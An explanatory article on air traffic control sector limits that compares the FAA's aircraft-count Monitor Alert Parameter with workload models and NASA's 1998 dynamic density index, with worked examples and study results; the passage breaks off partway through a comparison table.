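# Dynamic density and other traffic complexity metrics as alternatives to aircraft counts

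## Aircraft counts as the limit on a controller's sector

Traffic complexity metrics are numerical measures of how hard air traffic is to control. A simpler measure is the count of aircraft in a sector, a block of airspace worked by one controller or a small team. Because a controller can keep only so many aircraft apart at once, traffic managers in the United States slow or divert flights when the count in a sector is likely to rise too high. Since the mid-1990s, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and their contractors have tried to replace or supplement the count with complexity metrics. The best known is dynamic density, an index that combines the count with weighted measures of how the aircraft are moving.

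Two sectors with ten aircraft each can require very different work from their controllers. In one, the ten fly in a single line at the same altitude and speed, and the controller accepts each from the sector behind, watches the gaps and passes it to the sector ahead. In the other, the ten come from several directions and converge. That controller has to work out which pairs will pass too close, decide which aircraft should turn or climb, give the instructions, and check that moving one aircraft has not put it in the way of another. Ten aircraft make 45 possible pairs. In the line, only the nine pairs of neighbors matter much, but where paths converge, any of the 45 might. The count is ten in both sectors because it depends only on how many aircraft are inside the boundary, not on their headings, altitudes or distances from each other.

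### Sectors and the people who work them

En route centers are the US facilities that control flights between airports. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, some stacked on top of others. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* uses the word "sector" for both the airspace and the team that works it. The team member at the radar position talks to the pilots and uses radar to keep aircraft apart. The FAA lists "Ensure separation" first among that person's duties, and the whole arrangement exists to prevent a loss of separation, an error in which two aircraft come closer than the required minimum. A radar associate can share the work, and the FAA also provides for coordinator and flight-data positions.

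Hanson, Gulding and Afshar pointed out in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)* (2016) that the limit on traffic is usually the controller's capacity and seldom the space in the sky. Dividing the airspace into smaller sectors helps only up to a point, because two controllers must coordinate a handover at every boundary. The FAA noted in a 1995 literature review that smaller sectors defeat their purpose once the extra coordination adds more work than they save.

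The traffic management coordinator, rather than the controller, decides how much traffic reaches the sector. Coordinators reroute flights, move them to other altitudes, widen the spacing between them or hold them on the ground. They can therefore change a controller's workload before the controller can, but they have to act early, using a forecast. The FAA recommends that they look an hour and a half to two and a half hours ahead. Some of the flights in such a forecast have not taken off, and where an airline has yet to file a flight plan, the software uses what similar flights did in the past.

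### The Monitor Alert Parameter

The Monitor Alert Parameter, or MAP, is the aircraft count above which the FAA's software warns traffic managers that a sector may be overloaded. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explains that the software predicts how many aircraft will be in the sector during each minute of a 15-minute period, then compares the highest of these counts, the peak count, with the sector's MAP. If the peak is above the MAP, even for a single minute, the whole 15-minute period goes on alert.

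For more than two decades the threshold itself came from a rule of thumb about time. The FAA assumed that each aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's attention, which is three-fifths of a minute. Dividing the average time that flights spend in the sector by three-fifths gives the number of aircraft that one controller can handle, and dividing by three-fifths is the same as multiplying by five-thirds. Lai and Zelinski, in *Simplified Dynamic Density Based Capacity Estimation*, wrote the full rule as a formula with a floor of 5 and a ceiling of 18:

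MAP = 5/3 × average flight time in minutes, rounded to the nearest whole number, but never below 5 or above 18

If flights take 12 minutes to cross a sector, the multiplication gives 12 × 5/3 = 20. The ceiling lowers that to 18, the value listed for any transit of 12 minutes or more in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014). Facilities could raise or lower the baseline by up to 3, to between 15 and 21 for a 12-minute sector, or by more if the traffic management unit and representatives of the controllers' area agreed. The literature gives both 20 and 18 as the value for such a sector, depending on whether the ceiling is applied.

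The rule assumes that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of the controller's time. If each aircraft stays in the sector for 12 minutes, 20 aircraft would occupy the controller completely, and 18 would take up 54 seconds of each minute. This time budget does not explain the ceiling of 18 in sectors with much longer transits. In one Miami sector, where the average transit is 24.6 minutes, 18 aircraft would take up only about 26 seconds of each minute. Hanson and colleagues supposed that the FAA took 18 to be the most aircraft one controller can handle, however slowly they pass through.

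They accepted the idea of a time budget but objected to the constant 36 seconds, which they attributed to a lack of data on how long controllers actually spend on each aircraft in each sector. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2008), in *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, had similarly complained that MAP values reflected only the work of coordination between sectors. If flights took equally long to cross the sector, the single line and the converging traffic would get the same threshold as well as the same count. The formula would set the limit too high where flows merge and too low where all aircraft fly the same way.

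Even the average flight time depends on which average is used and which week is sampled. In 2015 data for the Miami center, Hanson and colleagues found one sector where the mean was 9.93 minutes and the median 5.00. The formula gives 17 aircraft from the mean and 8 from the median. Across seven ordinary autumn weeks, the choice of week alone shifted the calculated MAP by 1.9 aircraft on average and by up to 4.6 in one sector.

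Miami's published values often differed from the formula's. For Sector 3, the formula gave 18 and the center used 10. For Sector 46, it gave 10.6 and the center used 15. Hanson and colleagues had no record of the center's reasons, but flight times varied enormously in Sector 3 and were short and uniform in Sector 46. They concluded that local staff had used their experience to correct for complexity. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. If it is right, the published values already accounted for some complexity through manual adjustments fixed in advance.

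In its *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), the FAA dropped the flight-time table, saying it ignored the workload and complexity of particular sectors. The agency now takes the baseline from a workload-based model it developed with the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, but the baseline is still a number of aircraft.

The FAA's current *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* describes the MAP as a "numerical trigger value" for notifying staff, and an alert does not close the sector. When a red alert appears, traffic managers must analyze the period, tell the controllers' area what impact to expect, recommend a response, and log the "Action, if any, to be taken." They may also change the MAP for the day for reasons such as thunderstorms, turbulence or a failed navigation aid. Hanson and colleagues likewise described the MAP as "not a set capacity limitation." They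 wrote that the usual responses are to accept the heavy load briefly, split the sector in two or add a controller, and that delaying or rerouting flights comes later, in exceptional cases.

Simulation studies can treat a sector's aircraft-count value as a fixed limit, although in practice it is a prompt for someone's judgment. Lai and Zelinski, for example, had their simulator hold flights back so that no sector exceeded its value. Delay figures from such a study therefore reflect stricter limits than those controllers work under.

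### Faults of the peak count

In a 2003 MITRE study, *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management*, Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke found three faults in the peak count.

The MAP alert does not account for how long a peak lasts. Suppose the MAP is 15. A sector with 14 aircraft in every minute of a 15-minute period raises no alert, while a sector with 16 aircraft for one minute and 9 for the other fourteen does, even though the first controller has a much heavier load over the period. The FAA's 2014 order addressed this by advising traffic managers to act mainly on overloads expected to last more than about five minutes.

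The peak count also jumps when a few flights enter or leave slightly early or late. If one aircraft leaves a full sector a minute later than predicted, it overlaps with the next arrival and the peak goes up by one, though the work has hardly changed. Gilbo and colleagues reported that an alert can turn on and off repeatedly while the traffic manager watches, because the software refreshes its forecast every minute. They also criticized the fixed 15-minute periods, because two isolated overloaded minutes, one on each side of a boundary, put a full half hour on alert.

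The peak count also does not reflect the traffic mix. The same number of flights can require very different amounts of work, depending on how the flows cross, which aircraft are climbing or descending, and the weather.

The only flaw that requires something other than a count is the neglect of traffic mix. Gilbo and colleagues showed this with a different alerting rule still based only on aircraft numbers. In one version, an alert begins after three overloaded minutes close together and ends after three normal minutes in a row. They applied it to a real forecast for a sector with a MAP of 15. The existing rule had put a full hour on alert, while theirs put 23 minutes on alert, in two stretches where nearly every minute was over the limit. So if a complexity index outperforms the peak count, that does not necessarily mean complexity matters. Part of the index's advantage may come from averaging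 over several minutes, and a better-designed count would have that advantage too.

### Complexity, taskload and workload

Researchers often use the terms "traffic complexity", "taskload" and "workload" interchangeably, which confuses arguments about metrics. Traffic complexity means the features of the traffic and airspace that make a given number of aircraft harder or easier to control. Taskload is the demand on the controller, which researchers can measure from the traffic or from observable activity such as radio calls and keyboard entries. Workload is the effort the controller experiences in meeting that demand, and researchers usually measure it by asking the controller to rate it.

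The FAA's 1995 review described how complexity leads to workload. It attributed complexity to fixed features of the sector, such as its size and airways, combined with the changing pattern of traffic, and held that neither is very informative alone. In a 1983 experiment described in the review, Buckley and colleagues tested 31 controllers on two sector layouts at three levels of traffic, and the effect of density on performance depended on the layout. A 1963 experiment by Davis and colleagues varied the traffic mix, and controllers spent significantly more effort on communication when 70 percent of the traffic was arriving or departing than when 30 percent was.

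The review treated the controller's strategies, the equipment, and individual differences in skill, age and experience as factors that affect how much workload a given level of complexity produces. Controllers keep their workload down by switching to procedures that take less effort as traffic gets harder. Equipment can also change the relation between complexity and workload. After an automated radar system came into use in the 1970s, controllers handled more aircraft at the same pace of work. A metric computed from traffic data can describe complexity and estimate taskload, but it does not include these factors. Two controllers may give different ratings to identical traffic, and no formula based on the traffic alone could match both.

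### Correlation, R² and regression weights

Most of the evidence on these metrics comes from attempts to predict workload or difficulty ratings from traffic. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relation. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a statistical model accounts for, from 0 to 1. A regression finds the weights that bring the model's predictions closest to the actual ratings.

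Here is an invented example with four samples of traffic, rated for workload on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Aircraft | Converging pairs | Actual rating | Predicted from count alone | Predicted from count and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The average rating is 4.5, and the squared distances of the four ratings from that average add up to 21. With the count alone, the squared errors of prediction add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 5/21, or 0.76. (The correlation between count and rating is 0.87, and with a single predictor R² is just its square.) With converging pairs included, the errors shrink to 1 and R² rises to 0.95. The fitted equation is

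rating = −6.5 + 1.0 × aircraft + 0.5 × converging pairs

The weights, 1.0 and 0.5, mean that one more aircraft adds a point to the predicted rating if the number of converging pairs stays the same, and one more converging pair adds half a point if the number of aircraft stays the same. The aircraft count alone still predicts the rating well here, even though it omits the effect of converging pairs, because most busy sectors are also hard.

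The size of a weight is a poor guide to importance because it depends on the units. In the index that Lai and Zelinski used, the weight on the number of aircraft is 2.2 and the weight on traffic density is 30,000. Density is the number of aircraft divided by a large volume of airspace, so it is tiny and needs a huge weight to affect the total. Weights also become unreliable when the inputs rise and fall together, as counts and converging pairs tend to do in real traffic, because the regression then has little basis for separating their effects. Adding a term to a regression, even a meaningless one, never lowers R² when R² is measured on the samples used to set the weights. An index with a dozen terms that include the aircraft count will therefore always fit those samples at least as well as the count alone, and the fairer comparison is on traffic that wasn't used to set the weights.

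## The case for keeping the aircraft count

An aircraft count is easy to check because anyone with a radar display can count the aircraft in a sector and get the same result. Nobody has to fit weights to controllers' ratings first. Idris and Shen (2013) proposed a far more elaborate measure in *Estimating Airspace Capacity Based on Risk Mitigation Metrics*, but they granted that a limit on the count is attractive because it is easy to measure and control.

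The ease of controlling an aircraft count matters most to the traffic management coordinator, who has to respond to overloads. Masalonis and colleagues observed that if a sector is three aircraft over its threshold, the solution is to remove three flights. A dynamic density equation produces an abstract number, from which the coordinator cannot tell what to change.

The invented equation in the previous section, which predicted a rating of 7.5 for 12 aircraft with 4 converging pairs, shows the difficulty. If the limit were 6, the coordinator could remove two aircraft that converge with no others, remove one aircraft that belongs to a converging pair, or keep all 12 and change altitudes so that three of the pairs no longer converge. An equation with a dozen terms would allow many more combinations, and the coordinator would need software to work out how much each flight adds to the score.

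A coordinator may find the count easy to act on, but that does not guarantee that the action helps. Removing any three flights satisfies the count, even if all three come from an orderly line and the converging aircraft stay. Masalonis and colleagues wanted to give coordinators a few separate measures, rather than the count alone, so that coordinators could tell what caused a high value.

The aircraft count also meets the four conditions that Masalonis and colleagues set out for a complexity metric: adding an aircraft should not lower the metric, shrinking the airspace or speeding up the traffic should not lower it, moving one aircraft farther from all the others should not raise it, and the choice of map coordinates should not affect it. The count meets the second and third only because it ignores speed and distance. A fitted index can fail even the first, because ordinary regression can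 produce negative weights.

Within a single sector, count and complexity usually rise together. If the routes and the mix of flights stay much the same from day to day, a higher count means more pairs of aircraft to watch and more aircraft climbing or descending. Staff who know the sector can set its threshold to suit the usual traffic, as the Miami center may have done, and the count then works as a proxy for complexity until the traffic becomes unusual. The relation is weaker between sectors. *En Route Sector Capacity Model* (Welch, 2015) reports that, in national data from 2007, sectors where many aircraft changed altitude were only somewhat more common at high traffic densities.

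Local adjustments to aircraft-count thresholds have not always reflected sector size. Welch, Andrews and colleagues, in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, plotted the thresholds of sectors in the northeastern United States and found that 15 and 16 were the most common values for both small and large sectors. Sixteen aircraft in a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles would be more than ten times as dense as the traffic in an average-sized sector there. Welch and colleagues proposed keeping an aircraft count as the limit but calculating it from the time controllers spend on their tasks.

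### A limit calculated from controller time

MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the model in work sponsored by NASA, extending one that D. K. Schmidt published in the 1970s. Its basic quantity is workload intensity, the share of the controller team's time that a task takes up. This equals how often the task occurs multiplied by how long it takes. A 15-second task that comes up once a minute has a workload intensity of 0.25.

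Simulations that represent every task for every aircraft already existed, but they were too complex for use during live operations. Welch and colleagues instead grouped the tasks into four types and added up their intensities. In the form they published in 2008, the total is

G = Gb + τt × N/T + τr × N/P + τc × (2 × Mh × Mv × V × N²)/Q

where N is the number of aircraft in the sector and G is the share of the team's time in use. The four terms are:

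- Gb, background work. The team configures displays, talks to supervisors and checks the weather forecast however many aircraft there are.
- τt × N/T, handoff work. A handoff is the transfer of an aircraft from one sector to the next. T is the average time an aircraft takes to cross the sector, so N/T is the rate at which aircraft pass through, and τt is the time the team spends on each one's transfers.
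- τr × N/P, recurring work, such as scanning the traffic and checking that aircraft keep to their cleared paths. Each aircraft needs τr seconds of this every P seconds for as long as it stays.
- The last term, conflict work. Mh and Mv are the horizontal and vertical distances within which two aircraft count as being in conflict, V is the average speed at which pairs of aircraft close on each other, Q is the volume of the sector, and τc is the time needed to resolve one conflict.

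The conflict term follows from geometry if the aircraft are spread evenly through the sector. Suppose a box around one aircraft extends Mh to each side and Mv above and below. The box moves at speed V relative to the other traffic, so it sweeps through a volume of 2Mh × 2Mv × V every second. The sector holds N/Q aircraft per unit of volume, so this aircraft encounters 4 × Mh × Mv × V × N/Q others per second. Multiplying by N aircraft counts each encounter twice, so halving the result gives the rate in the equation. Conflict work therefore grows with the square of the count, because doubling the number of aircraft also doubles how many others each one encounters.

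The model finds a sector's limit by setting G to 0.8 and solving for N. The 0.8 comes from Schmidt's simulation experiments, in which controllers reported that a sector had reached its maximum when their tasks filled 80 percent of the available time.

Welch and colleagues worked through a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that aircraft take 20 minutes to cross. They used a background load of 0.1, 15 seconds per aircraft for handoffs, 2 seconds every five minutes for recurring tasks, and 50 seconds per conflict. The conflict distances were 7 nautical miles and 1,000 feet, and the closing speed was 440 knots. With distances in nautical miles and times in seconds, the equation becomes

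0.8 = 0.1 + 0.0192 × N + 0.00141 × N²

The positive solution is about 16.5, so the limit is 16 aircraft.

| Aircraft | Background | Handoffs | Recurring | Conflicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

When the count rises from 8 to 16 aircraft, handoff and recurring work double and conflict work quadruples. Some researchers put the maximum share of busy time closer to 0.7 than 0.8. Using 0.7 here would lower the limit to 14 aircraft.

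Unlike the MAP's flight-time formula, the model can give different limits for an orderly line of aircraft and for converging traffic. If the closing speed in the example falls from 440 to 200 knots because most aircraft fly the same way, and nothing else changes, the limit rises from 16 to 21. The limit also depends on the sector's shape, because aircraft take longer to fly the length of a long, narrow sector and handoffs are less frequent. Welch and colleagues compared two real sectors of about 10,000 cubic nautical miles and calculated a limit of 16.3 aircraft for the one 170 miles long and 12.9 for the one 80 miles long.

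### How well the model fits observed traffic

Welch and colleagues inferred the task times from the largest numbers of aircraft that sectors had held, rather than by timing controllers at work. In 2007 they took the busiest five-minute period in each of 455 northeastern sectors over three clear-weather weekdays. The average peak was 9 aircraft, and many sectors had too few flights to reach their capacity. They therefore had to fit the model to the upper edge of the data, so that few sectors exceeded their calculated limits. Ten sectors did, but only two by more than two aircraft. The largest excess was eight aircraft, in a Toronto sector that contained a major airport.

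In 2008 Welch and colleagues refined the fit on 425 sectors with a scoring rule. A sector earned three points if its peak aircraft count equaled the calculated limit, two if it was one aircraft away and one if it was two away. A peak further below the limit scored nothing, on the assumption that demand had been low. A sector lost nine points if its peak was three aircraft above the limit, and ten more for each additional aircraft.

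They then replaced general assumptions with measurements from each sector. The first version of the model estimated crossing times from the sector's length, and the second used the times flights actually took. The third also allowed for climbs and descents. A controller can't be sure how fast an aircraft will climb or exactly where it will level off, and so keeps a larger band of altitudes clear around it. The model represents this by raising the vertical conflict distance from 1,000 feet when all aircraft fly level to 2,700 feet when all of them change altitude.

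| Version of the model | Peak equal to limit | Peak within two of limit | More than two above | More than two below | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing time estimated from length | 16 | 115 | 2 | 308 | 155 |
| Crossing time measured | 22 | 169 | 4 | 252 | 229 |
| Altitude changes added | 38 | 195 | 6 | 224 | 267 |

Each measurement improved the fit, which is some evidence that climbing traffic lowers the number of aircraft a team can handle. But more than half of the sectors still peaked well below their limits. Since the rule gave those sectors zero, it could not distinguish a sector with little demand from one whose calculated limit was too high.

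The model compared less favorably with the existing thresholds, the MAP values. On one day's traffic in 25 sectors of the New York center, the two earned identical scores. The model came within two aircraft more often, but the MAP values were exactly right more often. The model did better in small sectors, where the MAP values did not account for the extra conflict work. The New York data did not include altitude changes, so the model ran without its correction for them.

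Welch's 2015 report used much more data, with 8,922 daily peaks from the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the 20 continental centers. Welch required at least 95 percent of the calculated limits to exceed the observed peaks, then minimized the average gap between the two. The full model left an average gap of 5.9 aircraft, while a rule based only on handoffs, with its constants refitted to the same data, left 6.8. Welch put the improvement at about 15 percent. Most of each gap reflects low demand, so the gaps don't measure how far the limits are from the true capacity.

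Even this modest advantage is uncertain. Welch used the full model to decide which 248 peaks to discard as atypical of en route sectors, then compared all the models on the rest, which may have favored the full one. But traffic managers had been using MAP values to limit traffic, so the peaks partly reflected the rule the model was meant to improve on. Welch acknowledged that this probably helped the handoff-only rule.

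Neither fit used workload ratings. The data show how many aircraft controllers handled, but give little indication of how hard they found it or how long they could have continued. In the New York center, few peaks above 13 aircraft lasted more than two minutes, so Welch described the calculated capacity as what an experienced team could manage in short bursts under favorable conditions. The data do not support using that capacity as a limit for sustained traffic.

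The inferred task times also changed greatly from one fit to the next. *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) gives an intermediate set of times.

| Year | Handoff time per aircraft | Recurring time per aircraft every 10 minutes | Largest source of work near capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 15 s | 4 s | Conflicts, in long sectors |
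| 2008 | 28 s | 0 s | Handoffs, except in very small sectors |
| 2013 | 14 s | 9 s | Handoffs, in most sectors |
| 2015 | 3.2 s | 17 s, more with altitude changes | Recurring tasks, except in very small sectors |

The estimated handoff time fell from 28 seconds to 3 because the data and scoring rules changed and several combinations of task times fit the same peaks almost equally well, not because controllers' handoffs became faster. Welch and colleagues showed that, in one fit, they could vary the constants so that average capacity moved by only 2 percent while conflict work fell by 34 percent and handoff work rose by 24 percent. The model's capacity limits are steadier, with a national average of 17.8 aircraft in 2013 and 17.5 in 2015. The model is therefore better evidence for how many aircraft a sector can hold than for what takes up the controller's time. It also gives up a plain count's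 advantage of having no fitted weights, because its task times are fitted weights expressed in seconds.

### Recalculating the limit when conditions change

The main objection to any fixed limit is that the mix of traffic can change within an hour. A sector near a large airport may have ten aircraft cruising level at 3:00 and another ten at 3:30, with half of the second group climbing after takeoff. A limit that suits the first half hour is too high for the second. Facilities can change the limit by hand, but they are unlikely to do so every time the mix changes.

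Defenders of the count can answer that the limit need not be fixed. The Lincoln Laboratory equation is quick to solve, and its inputs can come from a forecast. Welch and colleagues noted in 2013 that crossing times change with the wind and the routes in use, and that software could predict them from filed flight plans. A strong headwind, for example, lengthens the crossing, which spreads out the handoffs and raises the limit.

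They developed this reply most fully for thunderstorms. In *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather* (2011), Cho, Welch and Underhill explained that storms reduce usable airspace, which raises the conflict rate, and that rerouting aircraft around them adds recurring work. In the 10,000-cubic-mile example, blocking half the airspace doubles the conflict term and lowers the limit from 16 aircraft to 12, before any allowance for rerouting. The 2013 version added that allowance, along with extra time for coordinating handoffs. Its constants came from 28 days of traffic in eight centers, where most storms blocked less than half of a sector, so less data supports its predictions for heavier blockage.

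Welch and colleagues also simulated an alert for traffic managers that would forecast, up to two hours ahead, whether weather would cut a sector's capacity below 75 or 50 percent of its fair-weather level. To stop the alert from flickering, the software would keep it on until several successive forecasts indicated that it should end, and would require more such forecasts for times further ahead. They judged the results reasonably accurate and stable, based on an illustration with archived data.

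The reply is weaker against the original objection, which concerned changes in the traffic mix. The equation includes a term for closing speed, but the national fits used one average value for its effect in every sector. An orderly line of aircraft and converging streams would therefore still get the same limit unless someone supplied a separate estimate. The 2015 model does include the share of aircraft changing altitude, but only as a daily average. Welch valued that average for its stability, but it cannot show a wave of departures at 3:30.

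Recalculating a sector's aircraft limit every minute from the current traffic mix would answer the objection that the limit ignores the mix, but would also make it harder to tell how many flights to reroute. Suppose a sector is three aircraft over its recalculated limit and the coordinator reroutes three climbing flights. The remaining traffic is easier to handle, so the limit rises, and rerouting two might have been enough.

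## The case for a weighted index of traffic complexity

A decade before Welch and colleagues proposed a better way to calculate the limit on the aircraft count, NASA researchers tried to replace the count itself. They were responding to a plan that would have let pilots choose their own routes.

### Free flight and the need for a new measure

In the mid-1990s, US airlines complained that fixed airways, slow approval of route changes and the limited precision of radar cost them time and fuel. In 1995 RTCA, a nonprofit organization that advises the FAA, proposed a remedy called free flight in its *Task Force 3 Final Report on Free Flight Implementation*. Pilots and airlines would choose their path and speed during the flight. The FAA's *Free Flight* brochure listed only four reasons for restricting them: to keep aircraft apart, to avoid exceeding an airport's capacity, to keep flights out of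 special-use airspace, and to ensure safety.

Controllers would mostly watch, but they would have to take over when pilots could not find a safe way past each other. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gave reasons to expect trouble then. People remember a change they ordered better than one they only saw happen, so a controller might overlook an aircraft's new altitude. Aircraft would also no longer follow the same airways or occupy altitudes in a predictable pattern. In a simulation by Endsley and colleagues that the Council described, controllers' workload rose as the traffic lost this structure, and aircraft lost separation more often when pilots had the most authority.

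Traffic managers would therefore need to know in advance where traffic would become too complex to leave to the pilots. The Los Angeles Times' *Free Flight or Free-for-All?*, from September 1995, listed among its unanswered questions who would be in charge "when too many planes enter the same airspace." An aircraft count would help managers less than it does in ordinary traffic, because free flight would remove the regular routes that let a count stand in for complexity.

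GAO, Congress's audit agency, reprinted RTCA's recommendations in *FAA Has Implemented Some Free Flight Initiatives, but Challenges Remain* (1998). RTCA recommended enhancing or replacing the FAA's alerting function for sectors, including a way to measure controllers' workload and complexity. It also recommended developing tools to "measure and predict dynamic density," and wanted sectors whose boundaries could change with the traffic. Mills (1998), in *The Combination of Flight Count and Control Time as a New Metric*, explained that managers could use a forecast of dynamic density to decide when to redraw those boundaries.

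The FAA already had a formula for complexity. Mills noted that the agency used it once a year, on data from peak periods, to review how it had divided its airspace. RTCA wanted a value that managers could calculate for current or upcoming traffic.

It was less clear what the new value should measure. Mills quoted RTCA's description of dynamic density as "the projected workload and safety of future traffic in an operational environment." Kopardekar and Magyarits, in *Dynamic Density*, quoted a different phrase from the same report, "the essential factors affecting conflict rate in both en route and terminal airspace." Researchers can calculate a conflict rate from aircraft paths alone, but must study controllers to learn about workload. Most later research focused on workload.

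The National Research Council's panel doubted that giving pilots broad authority would be safe. It preferred to add more direct, fixed routes and leave controllers in charge of separation. It also wanted traffic to stay simple enough for a controller to take over if the automation failed, so a measure of complexity was needed even without full free flight. Two decades later, in *Survey of Methods to Predict Controller Workload for Real-Time Monitoring of Airspace*, Roychoudhury, Spirkovska and colleagues (2018) still called aircraft counts a crude approximation of workload. They looked ahead to a system in which aircraft separate themselves and controllers step in only when something goes wrong.

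### The eight terms of the 1998 index

Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues built and tested the first NASA version in *Dynamic Density* (1998), which shares its main title with the later paper by Kopardekar and Magyarits. They first informally interviewed three working controllers from the Oakland center and two former controllers at NASA's Ames Research Center. They wanted a measure that software could compute during live operations, so they kept only the eight factors that it could derive from radar tracks and related flight data.

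Every two minutes, the software counts how many aircraft in the sector meet each of these conditions:

| Term | Aircraft that count toward it |
|---|---|
| Heading change | Turned by more than 15 degrees during the two minutes |
| Speed change | Changed speed by more than 10 knots, or 0.02 of the speed of sound |
| Altitude change | Climbed or descended by more than 750 feet |
| Neighbor within 5 miles | Nearest other aircraft is 0–5 nautical miles away |
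| Neighbor at 5–10 miles | Nearest other aircraft is 5–10 nautical miles away |
| Conflict within 25 miles | In a predicted conflict with an aircraft now 0–25 nautical miles away |
| Conflict at 25–40 miles | In a predicted conflict with an aircraft now 25–40 nautical miles away |
| Conflict at 40–70 miles | In a predicted conflict with an aircraft now 40–70 nautical miles away |

The index multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results together, and then adds the number of aircraft in the sector.

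The distances in the conflict terms are the current separation between the two aircraft, not their predicted closest approach. The software looked up to 20 minutes ahead and predicted a conflict if two aircraft would pass within 10 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, or 2,000 feet at altitudes above 29,000 feet. Laudeman and colleagues used three ranges because they thought the work a conflict creates might depend on how far apart the aircraft still were. To avoid counting the same aircraft twice, they left aircraft in predicted conflicts out of the neighbor terms.

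The neighbor terms use straight-line distance in three dimensions. A thousand feet of altitude is about a sixth of a nautical mile, so height makes almost no difference to that distance. Two aircraft cruising level, one directly above the other at the required vertical separation, each count as having a neighbor within 5 miles. The terms therefore measure crowding whether or not it is dangerous.

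Like the peak count, the index changes in jumps because of its cut-offs. An aircraft that turns 14 degrees adds nothing to the heading term, while one that turns 16 degrees adds a full unit.

### Why controller intent dropped out

The equation originally also included a term for controller intent, meaning the reason for an instruction. A 2,000-foot climb looks the same on radar whether it was a routine step toward cruising altitude or the solution to a conflict that the controller had spent a minute working out, even though the second involved much more work.

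Radar tracks don't record intent, and Laudeman and colleagues judged that values for it would be difficult to establish in a controlled experiment and "virtually impossible" to establish in live operations, so they left the term out. They argued that the index could be useful without it if the remaining terms explained a substantial share of what controllers did.

This decision also shaped their test. Having excluded the controller's reasoning from the index, they chose to compare the index with observable behavior only.

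### The Denver study

The team installed its software at the Denver center and collected data on four high-altitude sectors, which carried arrivals, departures and flights passing through. It observed 18 sessions during the morning and evening peaks, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, for a total of 24.5 hours.

An observer with a laptop sat behind the controller at the radar position and logged events as they happened. Most were radio exchanges or adjustments to the radar display, such as zooming out, extending an aircraft's projected track or drawing a ring to check spacing. Observers also logged requests to repeat a message, pilots' errors in reading back instructions, and the flashing labels that warn of a possible conflict. The study used the number of events in each two-minute sample as its yardstick. Before the study, the four observers had practiced at the Oakland center,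 where each pair agreed on 85 to 96 percent of events.

Laudeman and colleagues first gave all eight complexity terms a weight of 1. Over the 18 sessions, the correlation with the controller's activity averaged 0.74 for this equal-weight index and 0.57 for the aircraft count. Based on the squares of those averages, the index explained 55 percent of the variation in activity and the count explained 33 percent. The index had the higher correlation in 17 of the 18 sessions, although the margin varied widely.

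| Session | Denver sector | Index and activity | Count and activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 28 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 14 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Nobody had fitted the weights to the Denver data, so the advantage of 22 percentage points cannot come from the automatic gain in R² when terms are added to a regression. The terms also carried mostly separate information. Their correlations with each other were low, except for one of 0.50 between altitude changes and speed changes, which often happen together.

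The results also weaken the case for using the count as a proxy within a single sector. In four of the sessions, the count's correlation with the controller's activity was between 0.16 and 0.32, while the index's was between 0.60 and 0.72. Each session took place in one sector and lasted no more than two hours. If the number of aircraft stayed nearly constant during a session, the count could not have correlated strongly with anything, but that is a weakness in a measure meant to warn of changes in difficulty.

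### What the yardstick measured

Counting a controller's actions measures taskload rather than workload. It is also partly circular, because an aircraft under radar control usually turns when the controller tells it to. The turn raises the index, and the radio call that caused the turn raises the activity count. The two would therefore correlate somewhat even if turning aircraft made the sector no harder to control.

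The same applies, less directly, to the conflict terms. The observers' log included the conflict warnings that flashed on the controller's display, so a predicted conflict could raise both the index and the logged activity before the controller responded.

Laudeman and colleagues gave a similar explanation for two of the weights they later fitted. They thought turns mattered because controllers in these sectors were steering arrivals toward Denver. They suggested that crowding may have mattered because aircraft close together near a sector boundary all check in or out by radio at about the same time. These are real tasks, and a busy radio is a burden, but the study is better evidence that the index tracks what controllers do than that it identifies what makes their work hard.

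Some of the controller's work also did not appear in the radar data. In bad weather, almost every pilot entering a sector asked for a report on turbulence ahead. These requests kept the controller busy on the radio without changing any aircraft's path, so they could not affect the index.

### The regression formula

Laudeman and colleagues then asked whether unequal weights would do better. They divided their 729 two-minute samples into two halves, used 364 to fit the weights by regression, and kept 365 to test them. Two terms, speed changes and conflicts within 25 miles, received weights close to zero, and the team removed them. The final formula was

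dynamic density = 2.17 × heading changes + 1.85 × conflicts at 25–40 miles + 1.85 × conflicts at 40–70 miles + 1.02 × neighbors within 5 miles + 1.18 × neighbors at 5–10 miles + 0.88 × altitude changes + 0.79 × aircraft

Suppose two sectors each contain 12 aircraft. In the steady sector, all 12 fly straight and level, more than 10 miles apart, with no predicted conflicts. In the mixed sector, 4 aircraft are turning, 5 are changing altitude, 2 are in a predicted conflict with each other at a range of 25–40 miles, and 3 have a nearest neighbor 5–10 miles away.

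| Term | Weight | Steady sector | Mixed sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.79 | 12 × 0.79 = 9.48 | 12 × 0.79 = 9.48 |
| Heading changes | 2.17 | 0 | 4 × 2.17 = 8.68 |
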